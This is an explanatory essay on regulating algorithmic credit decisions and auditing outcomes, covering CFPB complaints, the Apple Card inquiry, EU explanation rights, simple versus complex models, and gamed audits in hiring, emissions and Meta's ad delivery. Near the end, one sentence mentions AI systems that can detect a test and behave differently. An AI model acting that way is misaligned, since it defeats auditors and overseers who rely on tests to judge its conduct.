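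The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019. Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent, and the most common problem was incorrect information, so the complaint system mostly handles faults that one person can see.

Companies reported giving non-monetary relief in 40 percent of credit-reporting complaints in 2025, but the rate varied widely by company. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline. The new administration halted most of the CFPB's work in February 2025, but Equifax had agreed to a legally binding order on its dispute process just before that administration took office.

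This comparison suggests that bureaus correct more reports when a regulator can punish them for not doing so, but it isn't conclusive. The order didn't mention how Equifax handles CFPB complaints, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties through another channel. In June 2026 the CFPB said companies had been using different definitions of relief. That could explain a lasting gap between companies, but it would explain Experian's sudden fall only if Experian had changed its definition.

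CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) finds that about 90 percent of people complaining about errors or failed investigations said they had already disputed the problem with the credit bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian usually reported earlier disputes in a larger share of cases than consumers did. The CFPB now tells people to dispute with the credit bureau first, and it is considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't. Because the records are so inconsistent, credit bureaus could send back many complaints from people who had already disputed the problem.

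The CFPB has a problem with misuse of its complaint system. Credit-repair companies file complaints in bulk, social media personalities encourage their followers to complain, and AI agents can now write complaints for people, so a surge in complaints about a company may show only that complaining has become easier.

In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing complainants' written accounts, which it had done with their consent for over a decade. It called the accounts "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences," according to *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (Jacobs, 2026). It also argued that unverified allegations harm companies' reputations, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports. An unrepresentative sample can't show how often a company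 breaks the law, but it can reveal problems worth investigating, which is how Jacobs, a data reporter, used the accounts. The CFPB will still collect and read complaints, but outsiders will have fewer leads.

### The Apple Card complaints

Married couples can compare the credit terms they each receive, which most applicants can't do. On November 7, 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders then described a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the card's credit decisions, reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

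The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact.

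At the department's request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. In every case, it could point to facts such as income, debt or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records, for example because only one was on the mortgage or because one had several credit cards and the other had one. The couples had compared their household finances, but the bank assessed each spouse as an individual borrower.

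This is good evidence that the bank didn't give women lower limits because they were women. The finding on disparate impact is harder to judge because the department published no approval rates or average limits by sex, no list of its controls and no estimate of any remaining gap. If wives more often have short credit records because the mortgage is in the husband's name, controlling for credit history could hide the effect of that difference. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

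The department did find faults in customer service and transparency. It read the law as requiring lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, so a customer with a surprisingly small limit got no reasons. She also had to wait six months to appeal. The bank was under pressure to launch by a set date and seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by their terms.

The bank dropped the six-month wait within days of the tweets. The card's website later began to describe the data behind credit decisions. In June 2020 Apple and the bank started a program that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debt, and approves them if they succeed. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The complaints therefore led the bank to treat its customers better, although the investigation didn't support their main allegation.

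### Europe's right to an explanation

An Apple Card customer with a low limit might have had a stronger claim to an explanation in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have applied these rules to credit scoring.

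The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, neither company would have had to explain much, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

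In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

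Under this approach, the applicant with three faults could learn that lower balances would have raised her score from 560 to 630. She could check whether the lender had her balances right, or pay them down and apply again. She still wouldn't learn whether the model scores people like her too low.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations often fail consumers because they contain too little information or too many formulas and weights. He wants lenders to justify a decision under legal and social norms as well as describe how the model reached it. A lender would then have to defend its use of an applicant's web-browsing history, for example, even if the model had applied it accurately. The applicant could dispute that justification as well as the facts in her file.

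The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but Górski points out that it gives way to more specific laws. For consumer loans, that law is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and lets them ask for a human review. The directive is too new for anyone to know how often those reviews will change a decision.

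### When someone else can overrule the company

Unlike the CFPB's complaint system, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can obtain the company's records, decide what would be fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and order compensation. The decision binds the company if the customer accepts it. The service also publishes its decisions and, for each larger company, the share of complaints it upholds, so other customers and the regulator can look for patterns.

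Car loans show how such decisions can affect many other customers. Many British dealers used to set the interest rate on a customer's loan and earned more commission for a higher rate. A customer could see her own rate, but not that the dealer could have offered a lower one. The FCA found the problem by studying many lenders and banned the practice in 2021. The ombudsman later upheld two customers' complaints about older loans, which prompted the FCA to begin reviewing past lending in January 2024. It later proposed compensation across the industry.

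An ombudsman is therefore the best of these mechanisms for correcting an individual decision. Credit-report disputes can also work, as they did for most people who filed them in the FTC study. But as Sheppard's case shows, an applicant can do little if the bureau won't consider her evidence and no regulator forces it to.

Public complaints are better at triggering audits, though they do so unevenly. The New York department noted that the people who first raised concerns about Apple Card could generally get credit elsewhere, which is partly why their terms surprised them. Someone refused by every lender has less reason to suspect any one of them, and would probably reach fewer people by complaining on Twitter.

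Individual explanations are the least useful on their own. They help when they point someone to a factual error or a change she can make. Otherwise they mainly reassure, because even when a model misjudges a whole group, each member can still receive four accurate reasons for her refusal.

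## Should regulators insist on simpler models that can be explained?

A lender that uses boosted trees has to work out its reasons for a refusal afterwards, and different methods of doing this can produce different reasons. A regulator could avoid this by allowing only models that people can read in full, such as a scorecard of a dozen lines. Górski calls these models interpretable and distinguishes them from "black boxes," which need extra software to explain what they do.

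### The case for a readable rule

Applicants can contest a readable rule more easily. Górski points out that someone who learns that a model counts her age against her can use that in court. With a scorecard, she can also check that the lender added up her points correctly. Outsiders can argue about whether the rule is fair. If a lender marks down people who scroll quickly through an online contract, that would be one line on a scorecard, and an examiner could ask what scrolling has to do with paying debts. In a boosted-tree model, the effect might be spread over hundreds of trees.

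Mistakes are also easier to find in simpler models. Anyone who adds up two lines of the Federal Reserve's scorecard can see that it favors some borrowers who once paid late over borrowers who never have. An examiner with a boosted-tree model would have to think to test for such an oddity.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, probably the best-known advocate of simple, readable models, finds that they tend to predict about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful variables, such as credit records. She has suggested barring complex models from high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

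Blattner and colleagues favor allowing complex models, but one of their comparisons supports her. They trained several kinds of model on 518 variables from credit files. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, boosted trees rated the borrower who repaid as safer 86.7 percent of the time, and logistic regression did so 86.3 percent of the time. One of their two neural networks did worse than either.

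However, a regression on hundreds of variables isn't easy to read, and even a regression on eight of them produced strange weights. One variable recorded whether the balance on a person's newest premium credit card was missing from the file, and another recorded whether that card's credit limit was missing. In predicting default, the first had a weight of +9.50 and the second had a weight of −9.49. The balance and limit are usually missing together, so the weights nearly cancel, but a borrower who saw only the first weight would think the missing balance had greatly increased her predicted risk of default.

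### Why policing the inputs isn't enough

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) argues that restricting the facts a lender may use no longer works when lenders use machine learning, because a model can reconstruct a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Regulators may be tempted to rely on such restrictions when a rule is readable, because they can see which facts it uses.

She tested this on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She removed each applicant's age, then used the remaining variables to predict whether the applicant was older than the area's median. The predictions correctly ranked one older and one younger applicant 84 percent of the time. For marital status, the figure was 90 percent. These were mostly traditional mortgage variables, so a lender with data on people's phones or shopping could probably predict these traits more accurately.

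Removing a protected characteristic can also widen a gap. Gillis simulates a world in which ability is equally common in two groups and makes people more likely to repay, but colleges discriminate against one group. In a simplified version, each group has 1,000 people, half of them able. Able people default 5 percent of the time and others 15 percent. In the majority group, all the able people and nobody else went to college. In the minority group, only half of the able people did.

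A lender that sees only college attendance will predict a 5 percent risk for graduates and 13 percent for everyone else. Its predictions then average 9 percent for the majority and 11 percent for the minority, although 10 percent of each group defaults. A model that included group membership would get both averages right, because it could treat a missing degree as weaker evidence against minority applicants. But using such a model would probably be disparate treatment.

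Regulators could also ban proxies, but they would have to decide what counts as one. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that none of its factors were "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics. The department dropped the provision from its final rule a year later. Testing factors one at a time would miss information that emerges only when a model combines many of them.

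The strictest option is a list of approved inputs. Gillis worries that such a list would protect people whom lenders already serve well. Traditional credit scores count mortgage payments but often not rent, and in 2010 about a fifth of American adults had no credit record or one too thin to score. She cites a CFPB finding that one lender's model, which used newer data and machine learning, approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, with average rates 16 percent lower. Those applicants would not have benefited if a regulator had approved only the traditional inputs.

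Gillis's argument is stronger against lists of inputs than against simple models. A scorecard with ten lines can't combine hundreds of clues about someone's age. But each line can still be a proxy, and reading the scorecard won't reveal how it affects different groups.

Regulators can require a simple scorecard without making it public, because an examiner can read it in confidence. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) raises the familiar worry that people will game a rule they can read, which is an objection to publishing the rule.

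### Regulating a model from a summary

A regulator can also allow complex models and regulate a short summary of them. Blattner and colleagues compare this policy with a ban on complexity. In their theory, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as racial gaps or losses in a recession. The regulator can set the weights in a short linear summary of the lender's model, but the lender decides everything the summary leaves out.

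Suppose a model uses two facts: whether an applicant has missed payments, and whether she has a home-equity line of credit, which lets her borrow against her house as needed. Half of all applicants have a credit line, and having one is unrelated to missing payments. The lender wants to score applicants with a credit line 10 points higher than those without. The regulator thinks they could get into trouble in a recession and wants them to score only 6 points higher. But the summary covers only the average score and the effect of missed payments.

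The regulator can set both of those. From its point of view, the lender will still score people with home-equity lines 2 points too high and everyone else 2 points too low. If the regulator bans the complex model and allows only missed payments as an input, people with home-equity lines will score 3 points too low and everyone else 3 points too high, so the complex model is better. If the regulator instead wanted to deduct 2 points for a home-equity line, the complex model would be wrong by 6 points and the simple one by only 1, so a ban would be better.

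Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let L be the lender's preferred prediction for an applicant and R the regulator's. The regulator should allow complex models if:

the part of (L − R) that the summary misses < the part of R that a simple model misses

Each side is the average squared error left by the best linear fit, so a ban makes sense when the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to summarize than the regulator's ideal model. This requires either a large disagreement or an ideal model simple enough that a ban does little harm.

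If a lender and a regulator differ only in which applicants they care about, a ban on complex models only does harm. For example, the lender may want accurate predictions for its average customer, while the regulator wants them for rural customers. With enough data, a flexible model can be accurate for both groups, but a simple one has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other.

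In the home-equity example, the regulator should have asked for a summary that showed the effect of home-equity lines. It could then have set the difference at 6 points and removed the disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation, because it uses the variables that best predict where lender and regulator disagree. Most existing software is designed to produce general-purpose explanations, which use the variables that best summarize the model's predictions overall. If the regulator is concerned about a racial gap, the targeted explanation uses the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they do little to predict default.

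### The credit-bureau test

Blattner and colleagues tried these policies on the files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80 percent of the files to train models to predict whether each person would default within two years. A simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent. The summaries and the simple models each used five variables. The researchers estimated race from names and addresses.

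| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general-purpose explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

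With either explanation, the regulator could shrink the approval gap further than with a simple model, and the predictions were more accurate. But the simple models did better than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, they reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but in the detailed results the gap fell to 1.8 or 1.0 points, depending on who chose the model.

The variables in the two explanations help show why targeting worked. The general-purpose explanation relied mostly on signs of past trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one included the person's average credit card limit and whether they usually paid off their balance. A high card limit lowered a borrower's predicted risk in the unregulated model, and the regulator's constraint removed that advantage, which helped people who had never been offered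 high limits.

The targeted explanation eliminated the gap in approvals but not in scores. Minority borrowers still had a predicted chance of repayment 4 points lower on average. A lender that used the scores to set interest rates would still charge them more, and a different cut-off could bring back a gap in approvals. Everyone in the data had already obtained a card, so the test can't show what would happen to people lenders normally refuse.

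The simple model was also a weak comparison. Its average squared error was higher than that of a regression using only a commercial credit score (0.1031). A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, not far above that of the unregulated boosted trees. So about 85 percent of the accuracy lost by moving from boosted trees to the lender's simple model came from cutting the number of variables to five, and the rest came from giving up the trees. Blattner and colleagues report that their results also hold with ten and twenty variables, but a well-built scorecard might still have come closer to the boosted trees' accuracy.

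Using only five variables substantially reduced performance. In a related test, the simple model approved 63 of every 100 people who went on to default, while boosted trees approved 53. The simple model also approved slightly fewer of the people who repaid.

For that test, the researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in a good economy and default in a bad one. The regulator cared only about the bad economy, while the lender gave the bad economy a weight of 20 percent. The targeted explanation again gave the regulator a better result than either simple model. The published figures imply a weighted error for the lender of 0.131 under the targeted explanation, 0.142 with a simple model the regulator chose, and 0.123 with a simple model the lender chose itself. The lender therefore gains from the targeted explanation only if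 the regulator would otherwise impose the simple model.

### What the regulator would have to know

The largest assumption is that the regulator knows where its interests differ from the lender's. If it watches for racial gaps while the lender is underestimating the risk of recession, a targeted explanation may show nothing wrong. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives an example in which a lender can choose a risky model, a cautious one or a merely inaccurate one. A summary of overall behavior might distinguish the inaccurate model from the other two without showing whether the lender had picked the risky one, which is all this regulator needs to find out.

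The regulator must also know what weights to demand. In the credit-bureau test, it gets them by building its own ideal model from the lender's data and summarizing that model. An agency that can do this can handle complex models, though it may lack the time or legal access to study every lender's model in full. It needs good data and skilled staff, and the theory assumes that it has as much information about borrowers as the lender does.

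A regulator would also need legal authority to order changes to a model. Federal examiners in the United States could hardly order a lender to change its model's weights to shrink an unintended racial gap, now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its credit rules. A regulator worried about bank losses could more easily order a change.

Gillis and colleagues think banning complex models may be worthwhile when a simple model loses little accuracy, when the firm and the regulator strongly disagree, or when the regulator knows little about how the firm trained its model. They also suggest stress testing as an easier alternative to a targeted explanation. The regulator runs the model on chosen test cases, such as applicants as they would look in a recession, and examines the decisions. This works well if the regulator can identify which people it is worried about but not which variables.

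None of this answers the argument from contestability. The theory of Blattner and colleagues leaves out the applicant, so it places no value on her ability to understand or challenge a decision. Gillis and colleagues also leave out privacy and ethical objections to particular inputs. A regulator could reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in return for a rule that people can dispute.

The evidence doesn't justify a general ban on complex models, but it supports making lenders show what they gain from complexity. A lender could train the best readable model it can and report how it differs from the complex one in accuracy and in gaps between groups. If the differences are as small as those between logistic regression and boosted trees here, the lender should have to explain why it needs the trees. The comparison would also help a regulator that doesn't yet know where its interests differ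 from the lender's.

### Asking for more when the errors look wrong

Cofone and Strandburg propose a middle course. Firms could use any type of model, but a firm whose error rates or gaps between groups look suspicious would have to justify them or disclose more. A suspicious pattern would only be a reason to investigate, so nobody would have to decide at the outset which measure of fairness the law requires.

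The firm's disclosures depend on the audience, because applicants, the public and competitors would use the same information differently. A firm might show a regulator something it could withhold from a rival. Cofone and Strandburg think firms can usually reveal the characteristics of their training data and the main design choices without helping anyone cheat or copy the system. They apply the scheme to language models and AI agents as well as to scores.

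Gillis and colleagues use a numerical example to support inspecting a model only after a bad result. In the example, a lender's data show either that a recession is certain or that good times are likely. The regulator wants cautious lending only if a recession is certain, but an unregulated lender always takes the risk.

| Policy | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
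| No regulation | 2 | 4 |
| Severe penalty for any bad result | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspect every model before launch | 2.75 minus the cost of an inspection | 3.75 |
| Inspect only after a bad result | 2.75 minus a quarter of that cost | 3.75 |

The severe penalty fails because it punishes bad luck. The lender becomes cautious even when good times are likely, and the regulator gains nothing. An inspection can establish what the lender knew when it chose the model, so the lender can take reasonable risks without fear of punishment. Inspecting only after bad results is cheaper, but people may already have been harmed by then. This approach also works only if the threat of punishment is credible.

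Cofone and Strandburg's trigger could be hard to apply in lending. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will sensibly refuse many people who would have repaid, so lopsided errors may only reflect the high cost of defaults. The lender also has to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Differences in approval rates are easier to measure, but they could equally reflect differences in base rates.

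### The European approach

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk because it affects people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance are also high-risk. The Act doesn't require lenders or insurers to use readable models.

Most of the duties concern how firms build and manage a system. According to Gillis and colleagues, the Act calls for a risk management process that considers foreseeable harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Training data must be relevant and representative, and developers must document their work and show that the system complies. National authorities can investigate a system after its launch. Górski adds that developers must give the firms using a system what they need to interpret its output, and that banks get some special treatment because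 they already follow other detailed rules.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also restricts inputs for consumer loans. Lenders must assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. This rule should exclude scores based on someone's friends on social media, but it wouldn't prevent the problem Gillis found in Boston, where ordinary mortgage data revealed a good deal about applicants' age and marital status.

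## What must an outcome audit have to be hard to game?

Since rules about inputs can't reliably prevent disparities, regulators also have to measure results. But a firm that knows how a regulator will measure it can sometimes improve the number without improving anything else. Take the lender from the earlier examples, which approves 60 percent of group A but only 450 of 1,000 applicants from group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose it redesigns its website in a way that discourages 70 people in group B from applying, all of whom it would have refused. It now approves 450 of 930, and the ratio rises to 0.81. The lender passes the four-fifths rule without approving anyone in group B it wouldn't have approved before.

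*Null Compliance* (2024) notes that researchers have long observed that a measurement becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions, especially near a cut-off. Firms may choose which results to report, behave better during a test or push borderline cases past the cut-off. Examples from hiring, car emissions and online advertising show how this gaming happens and what makes it harder.

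### New York's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate adverse impact ratios by sex and race. The employer must post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day.

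The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest evenly between an interview and a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other weighs the score and an interview equally, so it doesn't need one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and job applicants can't check that decision.

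For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. The study calls this "null compliance," because an outsider can count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't.

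Employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results, because a low adverse impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

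Selective publication can make the figures almost meaningless. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and half the tools fall below 0.8. If 20 employers with passing results publish them and one with a failing result does too, the published pass rate is 95 percent. If that one employer removes its report, the rate rises to 100 percent without any change to the tools.

By November 2024, Gerchick (2025) had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. Even the posted audits may not be comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

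The state comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 percent never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

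All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could detect an employer that had hidden one or never commissioned one. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had little chance of seeing any because it relied mainly on complaints, most of which never reached it. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to start looking for violations without waiting for a complaint.

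Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff could find more violations, but employers would still be the first to decide whether the law covers them.

### Testing cars on the road

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized a laboratory emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test, so the cars passed but exceeded emissions limits on the road. The software could recognize the test because laboratory tests followed a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under other conditions drivers might normally meet, without saying in advance what those tests would be.

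The European Union began adding a road test to its laboratory test in 2017. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives the car through ordinary traffic in towns, in the country and on motorways. Traffic and weather differ on every trip, so the software has no fixed pattern to detect. But because road measurements are less precise and manufacturers needed time to adapt, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

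A manufacturer could still prepare one car carefully for approval and sell customers worse ones. Since September 2020 the EU has therefore required national authorities to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

Outside researchers had shown that Meta, the owner of Facebook, delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and sex, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at once. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system to make the people who see each housing advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it.

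The settlement defines "variance" as the difference between the two audiences. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 58 percent of the advertisement's views, the variance is 8 percent. Meta had to keep the variance within 10 percent for one share of its housing advertisements and within 5 percent for a smaller share. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates their race with a version of BISG.

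The table covers advertisements with at least 300 views. The figures come from two reports titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's results.

| Share of advertisements within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Result | Target, December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
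| Race, within 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and its results improved from the first to the second. This record is much clearer than New York's because Meta couldn't decide that the rule didn't apply to it. Still, by the end of 2023 almost a fifth of the advertisements had a racial variance above 10 percent, and the targets did not tighten after that.

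A target of this kind rewards a company most for fixing cases just outside the limit. Suppose that of 100 advertisements, 75 have a variance of 8 percent, ten have 11 percent and 15 have 40 percent. If the company brings six of the ten down to 10 percent, the share within the limit rises from 75 to 81 percent, enough to meet the December target for race. The average variance falls only from 13.1 to 13.0 percent, and the 15 worst advertisements are as skewed as before.

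The settlement also counts views instead of people. If 500 men see an advertisement once each and 100 women see it five times each, men and women each account for 500 views. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance is zero, although five times as many men saw the advertisement. Meta could also reduce a variance by showing a housing advertisement to fewer men, without showing it to more women. It could therefore meet the targets without reducing discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines the settlement's effect on discrimination.

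Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same percentages. That rules out an arithmetic mistake, but a fault in the data behind the totals would have affected both calculations.

To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented a million users and 1,000 advertisements and had Meta process them. It found that the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy reduced the share of advertisements within the 5 percent limit for race from 54.2 percent to 32.9 percent. The effect was so large because nearly a third of the advertisements were within one point of the limit. In this test, the noise made Meta look worse.

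A later round of this work led Meta to discover that its real system had often drawn smaller samples of eligible users than it was supposed to. Guidehouse estimated that this fault had inflated the results by at most 0.13 percentage points. Meta had met its tightest target by 1.2 points, so it still passed. So even a reviewer with limited data can be useful if it tests the process as well as the final figures.

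A court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*). The Justice Department had said that it would go back to court if the system failed (IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*). Guidehouse issued two more reports in 2024, and Meta extended the system to job and credit ads. The settlement and Meta's duty to submit to these reviews were due to expire on June 27, 2026.

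### How much an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can put cases to a model herself depends less on the firm's own figures. How many cases she needs depends partly on how much of the model's output she sees. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor wants to know whether the model says yes to men and women at rates that differ by more than 5 percentage points. She submits one case at a time and after each one calculates:

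Λ = log(likelihood of the answers if the gap is above 5 points ÷ likelihood if it is 5 points or less)

Each likelihood uses the gap that best fits the answers so far. She declares a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, where the answers are 16 times as likely under a gap above 5 points as under a smaller one. She clears the model when Λ falls to −1.56, where the answers are almost five times as likely under the smaller gap. If she reaches 4,000 cases or runs out of cases before either happens, the audit is inconclusive.

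A decision doesn't show whether a person cleared the cut-off easily or barely. For one model with a true gap of 9.2 points, an auditor who saw only the decisions needed an average of 2,349 cases. Seeing the model's estimated probabilities hardly helped, but seeing the log-odds, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities, reduced the number to 708.

The study also tested equal opportunity, a standard that compares the model's answers only for men and women who actually earn more than $50,000. The table gives the average number of cases for the same type of model on two datasets.

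| Data and standard | True gap (points) | Decisions only | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, all people | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, all people | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, high earners | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

The size of the gap often mattered more than the auditor's access. With a gap of 17.2 points, decisions alone were enough to reach an answer after about 191 cases, but with a gap of 7.5 points, all three kinds of audit usually ended without one. Firms close to the limit will often get inconclusive audits, so a regulator that sets a tolerance also has to say what happens to them.

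Another drawback of fuller outputs is that the log-odds test compares the average log-odds of the two groups, and a gap in those averages doesn't prove a gap in decisions. An auditor could use the test to choose which models to examine and then confirm the result with decisions. Stopping early can also leave an auditor without an answer. In the first row of the table, the auditor who saw only decisions reached no conclusion in 5 of the 20 trials, but an auditor who always used all 4,000 cases got the right answer every time.

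### What makes an audit hard to game

An audit is easy to game if a firm can exempt itself. *Null Compliance* recommends that New York cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. It also suggests a common repository for audit reports, which would make missing ones easier to notice.

The cases should come from live data. An auditor can't try every possible applicant, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, as Cen and colleagues point out. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations. A random sample of real applications shows how the system treats the people who apply. The sample should include people who began an application and gave up, because otherwise a lender whose website discourages applicants would pass. Invented cases are still useful for testing whether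 changing one fact changes the decision.

The firm shouldn't know when the auditor will take her sample. Suppose a lender uses a biased model on 30 percent of days and a fairer one on the rest. If it knows the date of the audit, it can use the fairer model that day and pass. If the auditor picks 12 days at random, the chance that she misses every bad day is only 1.4 percent (0.7 to the power of 12). Each day's sample still has to be large enough to show the bias. Unannounced sampling matters even more with AI systems that can detect a test and behave differently.

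Someone other than the firm should choose the auditor. Suppose a hiring tool's true adverse impact ratio is 0.78, and audit results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single audit has about a 25 percent chance of showing 0.8 or better. A firm that commissions five audits on separate samples and posts the best has a 77 percent chance of posting 0.8 or better, even if every auditor is honest.

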